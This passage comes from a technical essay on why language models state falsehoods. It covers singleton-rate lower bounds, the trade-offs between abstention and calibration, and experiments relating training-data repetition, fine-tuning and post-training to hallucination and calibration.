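A nonzero δ lowers a model's floor by δ. With a billion examples, a δ of 0.05 would reduce it from 18.9 to 13.9 percent. Below about 330,000 examples, there is no floor.

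The floor for a million examples is low mostly because of rounding in the proof. The sampling term there is 0.118, but the intermediate steps in the supplement lose only about 0.039 before Kalai and colleagues simplify the expression. Without that simplification, the floor would be about 15.5 percent. The often-quoted figure of at least 20 percent is slightly too high. With unlimited data the floor is 19.5 percent, and the calibrated model that memorises and guesses has an error rate of 19.9 percent.

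A less realistic assumption is that the training data consist of questions and replies, and that users later ask those questions in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect even higher error rates where the assumption fails. I expect the difference to depend on what users ask about, with more errors than the theorem predicts for people who ask mainly about obscure relatives and fewer for those who ask mainly about Einstein.

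### Why "I don't know" in the training data doesn't remove the floor

The theorem's floor on the error rate applies even when the training text is free of errors, whatever proportion of the text is abstentions. A developer therefore could not remove the floor by deleting errors from the training text and adding abstentions. This counts against the idea that models guess because they have read too few admissions of ignorance.

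Suppose a billion training pairs all give birthdays, and 200 million of those birthdays appear only once. A developer then adds a billion replies of "I don't know", spread evenly over the questions. The number of singletons stays the same but the number of pairs doubles, so the singleton rate drops from 20 to 10 percent and the floor drops to about 9.1 percent. But a model that matches the new text abstains half the time, even on questions whose answers it has memorised. Between 18 and 20 percent of the dates it does give are wrong, about the same as before.

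The added "I don't know" replies teach the model how often to abstain, but not which questions to abstain on. In ordinary text, "I don't know" reflects what the writer didn't know, which differs from what the model doesn't know. A local newspaper prints a date of birth because the family supplied it, whether or not that page reaches the model's training set. A model that imitates ordinary text will therefore sometimes abstain on dates it has seen and sometimes give an answer for dates it hasn't.

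Abstentions would remove the floor if they were given for exactly the questions whose answers are missing, because α would be zero for each of those questions and the missing mass would therefore be zero. To write such data, a developer would first have to find out what a particular model doesn't know, which is a job for post-training. A base model could also abstain more often than "I don't know" appears in its training text, but this would increase δ.

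### Errors from poor models

Under the theorem, a model that misclassifies answers will produce errors, whatever the reason for the misclassification. The model may lack information, or it may have all the information it needs but be unable to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare the second case to using a straight line to separate the points inside a circle from those outside, which is impossible however many points we collect.

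Let m* be the lowest misclassification rate that any setting of the model's weights can achieve at any threshold. Since m is at least m*, the theorem still holds with m* in place of m. A family of models that can't represent a distinction therefore has a minimum error rate that extra training data won't lower.

If each question has exactly one valid answer among at least C choices, and abstaining is not an option, there is a stronger result:

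g(E) ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) m*

This bound has no calibration term δ, so a model cannot avoid it by being poorly calibrated. Any probability not assigned to the right answer goes to a wrong one. The bound also holds for two choices, where the general theorem fails.

A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the previous two. In the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", the two words before the second pronoun are "out of", so the model gives the same probabilities in both cases. If it continues with "her mind" with probability q and "his mind" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the sentence about the woman and q in the one about the man. If the two sentences are equally common, its error rate is one half for every q. A word-counting model with a longer window could use the first word, but the data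 needed to train such models grow exponentially with the length of the window.

Kalai and colleagues put the miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK" in the same category. If DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 had similar training data, missing facts can't explain why R1 counts the letters correctly and V3 doesn't. Unfamiliar questions may also contribute. Some models get the question of whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead wrong because such questions are rare in ordinary text. But in the letter example, they think the poor model is the larger factor, since R1 counts correctly.

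Limited memory can also make a model perform poorly. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) analyses a model that has to separate facts from other plausible statements with a fixed amount of memory. The model can accept a falsehood or reject a fact, and its memory limits how rare both errors can be at once. A stricter threshold for answering reduces the accepted falsehoods, but unless its memory grows, the model must then forget or decline more of the facts. Letting the model say "I don't know" doesn't remove this limit, because fewer hallucinations then come with more over-refusal.

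No practical model can reliably answer some questions, however much it can memorize. Suppose the training text consists of encrypted messages, each followed by its correct decryption, and the model has to decrypt a new one without the key. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can tell a correct decryption from a random message much better than chance, so m is close to one half. With many possible messages, the theorem then gives an error rate of almost 1 − δ, so a calibrated model that can't break the cipher will get nearly every decryption wrong. Unlike a birthday, the correct decryption is not an arbitrary fact, because the encrypted message and the cipher together determine it.

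## What would a model have to give up to stop stating falsehoods?

Both lower bounds on false statements subtract a term for miscalibration, so a badly calibrated model could in principle state no falsehoods. But poor calibration isn't enough, since a model that only made up claims about what people ate for lunch would be badly calibrated and almost always wrong. To avoid falsehoods about arbitrary facts, a model has to make some other sacrifice. It can stop saying anything new, cover only part of what is true, use more memory, or decline to answer.

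### Saying nothing new

Das and Srivastava define a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. The innovation rate, g(U) in the earlier notation, is the total probability of those statements. They keep Kalai and Vempala's setting but drop the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies.

In this setting everything in the training data is true, so a model can hallucinate only by producing statements that are not in it. A calibrated model must produce such statements whenever the missing mass, the probability that the source gives to statements absent from the training data, is above zero, because it has to match the source.

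Calibration plays no part in the step from innovation to falsehood. Any given unseen statement is true with probability at most e^(−s), so a model that innovates has at least a 1 − e^(−s) chance of giving some probability to a falsehood. For the rate of falsehoods, take any ε between e^(−s) and 1. With probability at least 1 − ε,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − e^(−s)/ε)

If there are 100,000 false accounts of a lunch for each true one, then at least 99.9 percent of a model's new statements about lunches are false, at 99 percent confidence. For birthdays, where an unseen date is right at most one time in 365, at least 72.6 percent of new statements are false at the same confidence level. A model that produces a new birthday 20 percent of the time therefore states a false one at least 14.5 percent of the time. Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives no lower bound for this case because it subtracts an allowance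 for lucky guesses from the singleton rate. In this bound, the allowance only reduces the innovation rate, the share of the model's statements that are new, by a proportion.

Das and Srivastava also prove a bound that holds with probability 1 − e^(−s), a confidence level at which the formula above becomes useless. If the world contains at most k facts, the hallucination rate is at least g(U)/(k + 1). A model will mostly produce falsehoods if it spreads its new statements widely, and will almost certainly pick a false one if it concentrates on a single new statement. With a million facts, however, the bound guarantees a hallucination rate of only about a millionth of the innovation rate, so it shows that falsehoods occur but not that they are common.

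Miscalibration therefore helps only if it makes the model innovate less. A model that recites its training data never hallucinates in this setting, but its miscalibration is at least the missing mass, because it gives no probability to the unseen facts that the source will state. The same argument applies to models that use search. Das and Srivastava treat a model and the documents it can retrieve as one system with a larger set of observed statements, which can still go beyond them. They expect feedback on the truth of a model's outputs to help more than search, because it could let the model distinguish some unseen truths from falsehoods.

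### Covering less of what is true

A model that can only recite gives up a lot, so it matters whether a model free to choose what to say could say new things without error. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that it could, given enough examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes the setting. A "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, which can stand for the true statements. An algorithm has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. It receives only valid strings, one at a time, and must keep producing valid strings that it has not yet seen. For every such list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan gave an algorithm that makes no more mistakes after some finite time.

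This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for most interesting lists, no algorithm can identify the true candidate from valid examples alone. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that the algorithm succeeds by repeatedly moving to more restrictive candidates, and that it may end up in a very narrow part of the true language.

Sets of numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose one candidate contains every positive whole number. Each of the others contains all the even numbers but only the odd numbers up to some limit, with one candidate for every limit. If the examples so far include odd numbers up to 99, they fit both the first candidate and the one whose odd numbers stop at 99. An algorithm that produces only new even numbers is safe in either case, but it misses half the numbers if all of them are valid. An algorithm that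 also produces 101 and 103 is wrong if the odd numbers stop at 99. More examples can't show whether the odd numbers stop, because any finite set of examples has a largest odd number.

A generator has breadth if it can eventually produce every valid string that it has not seen. The opposite of breadth is mode collapse, in which a model produces only a limited variety of outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that validity and breadth are incompatible for every list of candidate languages on which the true language cannot be identified. If an algorithm had both, its possible outputs would exactly match the unseen part of the true language. Another program could then identify the true language by comparing the candidates with those outputs, but Gold and Angluin had ruled out such identification for these lists. The comparison requires a way to check whether the generator could ever produce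 a given string. This is possible for any system that writes one token at a time, so the result covers today's language models.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that an algorithm that eventually settles on a fixed set of outputs cannot avoid producing invalid strings, even if it is allowed to omit finitely many valid ones. Allowing more omissions does help. Suppose we put the true language in a fixed order and measure the share of it that the algorithm produces at some point, over longer and longer stretches. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), an algorithm can always keep this share at one half or more in the limit while eventually making no mistakes, and no higher guarantee is possible for all lists. The share can fall to zero with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm.

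Tolerating some errors does not always increase coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages, coverage stays at zero however many false outputs the algorithm may produce. Those collections are too large to write as a list, since coverage of one half is always achievable for any collection that can be listed. The languages that computer programs can describe can be listed, so this result probably matters less for real models.

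Breadth requires less than generative calibration, because a model with breadth only has to be able to produce each truth, at any frequency. The theorems about breadth concern unlimited data, while the singleton floor concerns a finite sample. The theorems therefore show that the conflict remains as data accumulate, but they don't give an error rate for a particular model.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that validity and breadth are compatible for every list if the algorithm also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid. They take this as support for human feedback in post-training. This kind of feedback works slowly for arbitrary facts, since ruling out one wrong birthday still leaves 364 dates.

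### Using more memory

A model that has seen every fact can still hallucinate if it lacks the memory to store them exactly. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, by Guo and Li, assumes perfect data and a closed world, in which any statement absent from the training data counts as false. Missing mass therefore plays no part. The model gives each plausible statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. When facts are a vanishing share of plausible statements, the memory needed per fact is at least

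KL(μ_fact ‖ μ_false) = average over facts of log₂(μ_fact(x)/μ_false(x)) bits

where x is the score, and μ_fact and μ_false are the distributions of scores for facts and for falsehoods. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The more sharply the scores separate facts from falsehoods, the more memory the model needs.

Now let the model simply accept or reject each statement. If it rejects a fraction a of the facts and accepts a fraction b of the falsehoods, the bound becomes

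(1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/b) + a log₂(a/(1 − b)) bits per fact

A model that accepts every fact and 1 percent of the falsehoods needs 6.6 bits per fact. To accept only 0.1 percent of the falsehoods while still accepting every fact, it needs 10 bits. With only 6.6 bits, it can reach 0.1 percent only if it rejects about a quarter of the facts. As the share of falsehoods accepted approaches zero, the number of bits needed per fact grows without limit, unless the model rejects everything.

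Guo and Li also worked out which scores make the best use of a fixed amount of memory when training minimises the logarithmic loss. The best strategy gives every fact and a fraction q of the falsehoods the same high score, and gives the remaining falsehoods a score of zero. With b bits of memory per fact, q is 2^(−b), so ten bits leave about one falsehood in a thousand with the same score as the facts. No threshold applied to the scores later can remove these falsehoods without also removing all the facts.

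Small networks came fairly close to this limit. Guo and Li trained them to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. In a network with one weight per string, some false strings received the same high scores as true ones, and the scores carried about 12 percent more information than the minimum for the network's error rates. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model with two billion weights on 10,000 identification numbers, some random and others real ISBNs. Those runs were 14 to 22 percent above the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off.

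The memory needed per fact to avoid all errors grows without limit only if the number of plausible falsehoods per fact does too. For a fixed list of people, a table of birthdays takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits per person, and contains no errors. Recognising who isn't on the list can take more memory than storing the birthdays. If the people on the list are a tiny share of those whom users might ask about, the same formula gives 9.8 bits per listed person for accepting 99 percent of the listed names and only 0.1 percent of the others. An external database removes this requirement because the model no longer has to store the list in its weights.

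### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers claim more broadly that every possible language model must hallucinate. One version of this claim comes from computability theory. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) summarises a theorem by Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that there is a possible world in which any language model makes infinitely many errors.

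Arguments of this type use diagonalisation. We number all possible models and all questions, then define a world in which the correct answer to question n is one that none of models 1 to n gives. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onwards.

Bowen Xu accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes hallucination in practice. Real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a model with enough data and resources could in theory learn them all. The theorem also allows only one correct answer per question and counts "I don't know" as an error. That last objection seems the most serious, because admitting ignorance is not stating a falsehood.

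In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues object to how the theorem counts errors. A model can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely if people hardly ever ask the questions it gets wrong. They prove that with enough data of sufficient quality and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as desired, even in the worst case. They conclude that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

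Suzuki and colleagues' result is compatible with the singleton floor, which falls as the missing mass falls. If a source mentions a million birthdays equally often, about 4.6 million random documents from it reduce the missing mass to 1 percent. But the result proves only that a sufficient dataset exists, not that anyone could realistically prepare it. No one could prepare a dataset that includes a birthday nobody wrote down. Their argument rules out computability as an explanation for everyday hallucinations, but not a shortage of data.

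Other arguments that hallucination is inevitable rest on the limits of learning. Das and Srivastava describe a framework by Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) in which even uncalibrated models inevitably hallucinate. Bowen Xu bases his argument on generalisation in what he calls an open world, where a system faces tasks that nobody fixed in advance and the future may differ from the past. He accepts that developers can in principle correct errors about facts that were in the training data, but he considers errors in extending the data to new cases unavoidable, because no finite experience guarantees that a pattern will continue. A second model that checks the first one's answers would have the same problem, since it too must judge cases it has never seen.

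Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could combine a calculator with a database of questions and answers. It would give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to anything outside its range. The calculator would also produce correct answers that aren't in the database, because arithmetic follows general rules. Since this program never hallucinates, they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

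Xu replies that nobody wants an intelligent machine that answers only from its records. A system that stores the facts that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1. This is a good objection to the database as a product, but it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Xu grants that a model could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge. The remaining dispute is over how many useful answers a model gives up by declining, which depends on how well it can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

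### What declining does to calibration

For the single unknown birthday, always declining led to a miscalibration of α, the share of real replies that give a date. The same calculation works for many questions. "I don't know" is then the only answer above the threshold that defines δ, and the model gives it a probability of 1. Let μ(c) be the share of prompts that ask question c, and α_c the probability that the text answers it. Then the text declines with total probability Σ μ(c)(1 − α_c), and

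δ = 1 − Σ μ(c)(1 − α_c) = Σ μ(c)α_c

Here δ equals the share of prompts that the training text answers, so if the text answers 80 percent of them, δ is 0.8. The lower bound for arbitrary facts then allows an error rate of zero, because the singleton rate counts only training examples with an actual answer and so cannot be much above 0.8.

A model can decline to answer questions without losing answer calibration. Suppose a calibrated model declines whenever its confidence is below 50 percent. It withholds every answer below that level and leaves the rest unchanged, so the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are still right 90 percent of the time. If it always declines, it gives no answers to test, but the confidence it would have had in them can remain accurate.

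Declining to give a birthday improves a model's behavioural calibration if the model doesn't know the date, but damages it if the model does. A model that always declines therefore fails this standard on every question where its chance of being right exceeds the threshold for answering.

A model can sometimes tell whether it knows an answer more easily than it can produce the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in that language. A model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be, which is harder, so it will probably decline some questions it could have answered and guess on others it couldn't.

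### A budget for a million people

Suppose users ask a model for the birthdays of a million people, once each. The model can answer 800,000 of the questions correctly, but nothing in its training data bears on the other 200,000. In the training text, a date always follows such a question, so a calibrated model guesses a date for those 200,000 people too. About 548 of the guesses are right by luck and 199,452 are false, for an error rate of 19.9 percent across all million answers.

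A developer could insert 10,000 of the missing dates, all correct, or train the model to decline to answer. Suppose the training makes it decline on 90 percent of the birthdays it doesn't know and, by mistake, on 5 percent of those it does. The table compares these two changes with two extreme cases, assuming that neither change has side effects.

| Model | Correct | False | Declined | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
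| Guesses every unknown date | 800,548 | 199,452 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with 10,000 dates inserted | 810,521 | 189,479 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines on 90% of unknowns and 5% of knowns | 760,055 | 19,945 | 220,000 | 0.22 |
| Declines on exactly the unknowns | 800,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 0.20 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Inserting the dates lowers the error rate from 19.9 to 18.9 percent. The model loses no correct answers and stays generatively calibrated, but this fixes only the facts that someone has looked up. The developer would have to find and insert 180,000 dates to reach 2.0 percent this way. Imperfect declining reaches 2.0 percent without new facts, but it lowers the share of correct answers by 4.0 percentage points.

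Nearly all of that loss comes from the 40,000 people whose birthdays the model had learned but did not give. A model that abstained on all the birthdays it had not learned, and only those, would lose just the 548 lucky guesses. It would be badly calibrated in the generative sense, with a δ of 0.20, but behaviourally calibrated at any threshold from 1/365 up to its confidence in the dates it had learned.

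Whether declining to answer, even imperfectly, is worthwhile depends on how bad a false answer is compared with losing a correct one. In this example, the model that declines avoids 179,507 false answers but loses 40,493 correct ones. Under the scoring rule with a stated threshold, if the threshold is above about 18 percent, this model scores higher than the one that always guesses.

As the model learns more, declining loses more correct answers for each false one it avoids. If the model had learned 980,000 of the birthdays and declined at the same rates, it would avoid about 18,000 false answers and lose about 49,000 correct ones. Declining would then be worthwhile only at thresholds above about 73 percent.

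## Do trained models behave as the theory predicts?

The theorems about arbitrary facts put a lower bound on the rate of falsehoods, so they don't predict a given model's exact rate. They suggest that falsehoods should become more common as the singleton rate rises, and that a model whose falsehood rate is well below the singleton rate must be miscalibrated by roughly the difference. Researchers can check this most easily when they control the training data, because they know which statements are true and how often each one appears.

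### Experiments with a chosen singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran a direct test of this kind in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. *PNAS* published the paper in February 2026, with Kalai and Vempala as reviewers.

To control the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns copied each true fact a random number of times and then drew training examples at random from the copies. The number of copies came from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a fact gets more than x copies is

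x^(−γ), for x ≥ 1

With γ = 1, one fact in ten gets more than ten copies, and their copies make up much of the training set. With γ = 3, only one fact in a thousand does, so far more of the facts in the training set appear just once. Normal and Poisson distributions gave too narrow a range of singleton rates.

The first models were bigrams, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, taken from the film database IMDb. A bigram model learns only which items follow which, so it produces falsehoods by joining pieces of different true facts. For instance, it can go from an actor to a co-star and then to a film in which only the co-star appeared.

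Each model trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 more. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. A hallucination rate of 50 percent is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration rose too. If the theorem's assumptions hold here, a model with a singleton rate of 100 percent and a hallucination rate of 50 percent must have a miscalibration of at least about 0.44.

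Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship between the three quantities varied a lot with the model and the data, so they tested only its direction. Their bigram result supports that direction. But a bigram model would splice facts together even if its training data contained every fact in the world, so some of its falsehoods come from a poor model rather than missing information.

Miao and Kearns then tested transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. They fine-tuned four small pretrained models, continuing their training on 10,000 invented biographies that each gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. The researchers measured how often a freely written biography was false, and separately how often a model failed to complete a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is". With fewer singletons,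 the models learned faster, hallucinated less and answered the prompts more accurately.

### Repeating some of the examples

The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to state fewer falsehoods, so Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated some models. In the bigram models, they did this by counting the pairs of items in a random subset of the training examples a second time. When the subset was about 6 percent of the examples, this halved the hallucination rate in some cases, with the largest effects at high singleton rates. Counting all the examples twice had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities the same.

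The transformer T5-small was trained normally on data with a singleton rate of 27.65 percent for two-thirds of the run, and then 5 percent of the examples were repeated ten times each. The hallucination rate dropped by about 40 percent, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. Errors on the prompted questions dipped slightly and then levelled off near their earlier rate. Without the repetition, those errors kept falling slowly, but the hallucination rate stayed higher. The repetition therefore preserved the accuracy the model already had but prevented some further improvement.

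Much of the drop in hallucination may come from the model reciting its training data. If 500 of 10,000 biographies appear ten times each, the training set grows to 14,500 examples, of which 4,500, or 31 percent, are extra copies. A model that matched this mixture would produce one of the extra copies 31 percent of the time and otherwise write as before, so its hallucination rate would fall by 31 percent without it learning any new facts. Copying documents makes the model generate new statements less often, but it doesn't reduce the missing mass of the source.

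Miao and Kearns give a similar explanation, that repetition moves probability towards statements the model is confident about and away from the region where it can't tell rare facts from falsehoods. They warn that a model may then bring up the repeated facts too often. They compare this with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

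The timing of the repetition mattered, and it mattered differently for different models:

| Models | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Less hallucination (about 40% less in T5-small) | Little change | Little change |
| GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large | More hallucination | 8–10% less hallucination | Little change |

GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, because it reads and writes with a single left-to-right network, while T5 has separate networks for reading and writing. The recitation argument predicts less hallucination in both, so late repetition must have some other effect on GPT-2. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs learn from repeated data differently, but they didn't test this. They studied only two models of each type, so the cause could also be some other difference between the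 T5 and GPT-2 families.

The statistical support is also weaker than it first appears. Miao and Kearns report a significant reduction in hallucination in six of eight set-ups, but the significance test they describe compares how miscalibration was spread over high and low probabilities before and after the repetition, not hallucination rates.

They also propose a version of the bound for cases where the true frequencies are unknown. It replaces miscalibration with the distance between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training data. As stated, this version fails for a model that recites its training data. That model matches the training frequencies perfectly, so the formula gives a hallucination rate at or near the singleton rate, although the real rate is zero. The model's probabilities need to be compared with frequencies in fresh text from the same source instead.

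The largest open question is whether the singleton rate of a pretraining corpus governs how often a large base model produces falsehoods. These experiments used small transformers and templated biographies, and the models learned the facts in fine-tuning. Miao and Kearns also don't know whether repetition would harm rule-based skills such as arithmetic. Developers usually remove duplicates to help models generalise, and a 40 percent drop in T5-small's false biographies is a weak reason to stop doing so.

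### Singletons in scientific data

Uzunoglu and colleagues controlled the singleton rate in real scientific data, using larger and newer models. They used DNA as well as the materials described earlier. In the DNA task, the model received a sequence of 200 bases and had to propose one edit that would change the sequence's activity in three types of human cell by given amounts. A sequence counted as a singleton if no other sequence in the training set overlapped with it by more than 150 bases. The researchers built training sets with singleton rates from 0 to 100 percent, keeping the number of examples fixed.

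In both fields, the models found the right answer more often when the training set had more singletons. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the success rate on new materials, with sixteen attempts at each, rose from 21.3 to 27.8 percent. Diversity alone didn't explain the gain. When every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements, success still rose with the share of combinations that appeared only once.

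The effect of a higher singleton rate on falsehoods depended on which materials gpt-oss-20b was asked about. For materials in the training set, a higher rate led the model to propose more unseen formulas, all of them wrong because the right ones were in its training data. For held-out materials from the same database snapshot, both right and wrong unseen formulas became more common. For materials added to the database later, 98 to 99 percent of the probability went to unseen formulas whatever the singleton rate, and a higher rate turned some of the wrong answers into right ones.

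That last result does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the bound covers only text from the same source as the training data. The later materials were quite different, and 72 percent had combinations of elements absent from the training set.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained on the same data for three or five passes instead of one. Calibration error then rose with the singleton rate, and extra singletons no longer produced more correct discoveries. This fits their theory, in which miscalibration weakens the link between singletons and new statements. But the theorem uses generative calibration, whereas they measured answer calibration by comparing how often a formula appeared among the sixteen attempts with how often it was right.

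The data are real, but this is a test of fine-tuning. Both models had already been trained on a vast amount of other text, so a combination of elements that appears once in the fine-tuning set may also have appeared in that earlier text. Testing the bound on a large base model would require counting the facts that appear exactly once, in any wording, in its whole pretraining corpus, and then checking what the model writes.

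### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model wrong about things it used to know. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and hallucinate more once they have learned them. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause.

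They first asked a model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was consistently right and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. For a version of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on these test facts peaked at 93 percent while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts.

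The damage depended on which weights the training could change. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and store much of a model's factual knowledge.

| What the researchers trained | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
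| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, but with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects the old facts because the model hardly learns the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues got a better result with self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. Accuracy on old facts then fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty. A direct penalty on changes to the weights didn't work nearly as well.

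The researchers traced the damage to similar names. In one experiment, the model learned the countries of invented places such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. After it had learned a million of these, its accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. When the invented places had random codes for names, the drop was at most 4 points, even with a million places. If the model had been running out of capacity, its accuracy should have dropped sharply in both cases.

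Missing mass can't explain these errors, since the model learned the facts and then lost them. The theorems don't rule out removing such errors while keeping the model calibrated, and self-distillation removes most of them.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning teaches models a habit of answering. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. If those examples all had confident answers, the model will answer confidently. Kaplan and colleagues argue that habit can't explain their own results, because the random codes were just as unfamiliar as the invented names. This is a good argument about forgetting, since they tested questions the model had once answered correctly, but Kang and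 colleagues' finding concerns questions the model could never answer. That finding is one reason to expect that training can teach a model to decline.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked what small models, with 44 million weights by default, learned as they trained on invented biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. They then made no progress for a period roughly proportional to the number of people in the data, before they began to link individuals to their own details. From then on, they also gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data, though with less confidence than about people who were.

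Showing some people more often than others helped these models learn and shortened the stage without progress. The models retained even more if training began with a subset of the people and later moved on to everyone. Zucchet and colleagues reworded a person's biography each time it appeared, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

When the researchers then fine-tuned a model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover but didn't prevent the early loss. A toy network with no attention layers behaved similarly, which suggests that the loss arises in the feed-forward layers, as Kaplan and colleagues' experiments also suggested.

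In the earlier birthday example, the theory assumes that a calibrated model that doesn't know the date gives each day a probability of 1/365. Zucchet and colleagues' models instead confidently favoured particular wrong values for strangers. Both kinds of guess are nearly always false, so this miscalibration does not make the models more truthful.

The experiment's design may have encouraged the overconfidence. The training data repeatedly described the same fixed population, so the loss never penalised a model for being confident about people it had not seen before. The loss does penalise this confidence in a large pretraining corpus, where new people continue to appear.

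### Are base models calibrated?

The lower bounds are informative only if base models are fairly well calibrated. The best-known evidence is a pair of plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023 and that Kalai and colleagues reprinted in 2025. The plots compare the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer with how often such answers were right. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

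The questions were multiple choice, so GPT-4 only had to divide its probability among the letters A, B, C and D. This is an easy form of answer calibration, because the right answer is in the prompt and the response is a single token. A model could be perfectly calibrated on such questions and still invent biographies when it writes freely.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on questions without answer options. They collected 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Larger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than others, although earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size.

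The base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were unexpectedly underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common final answer was almost always right, but only a modest share of the 50 attempts reached it.

These tests are only indirect evidence about generative calibration. Measuring it directly requires knowing how often each statement occurs in the source. Miao and Kearns knew this because they built the source themselves, but nobody knows it for the training text of a large base model. Even for answer calibration, an average over thousands of questions can hide overconfidence on a minority of them, such as questions about people who don't appear in the training data.

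### What post-training changes

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. The third had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The third was badly miscalibrated, while the second's calibration stayed much closer to the base model's.

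This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining and preference training does not. It also means that "post-training destroys calibration" is too broad a claim, since the damage depends on the training objective. Three versions of a single model can't show how large the damage is in other models.

The chat format may account for some of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier researchers tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, where the model plays an assistant replying to a user. Such models often begin with a word like "Certainly", so the probability of the first token is a poor guide to their accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that tuned models are significantly more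 confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A model's knowledge of the fact is the same in both cases, so part of the overconfidence must come from the assistant role.

The wording of a question also matters more after post-training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on reworded versions of the same questions. The base model was well calibrated on single wordings, and averaging over several did little to improve its calibration. In the chat model, wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers.

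Post-training can make a model miscalibrated without making it hallucinate less, so miscalibration alone does not show that the model's error rate has fallen below the bound. Suppose a base model gives its best guess at a birthday a probability of 40 percent, and such guesses are right 40 percent of the time. If post-training raises the probability to 90 percent without changing the guess, a user who always receives the most likely answer still gets a false one 60 percent of the time.

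The post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were typically overconfident. This overconfidence makes a model's probabilities less useful as a warning of false answers, and it may not remove any of those answers.

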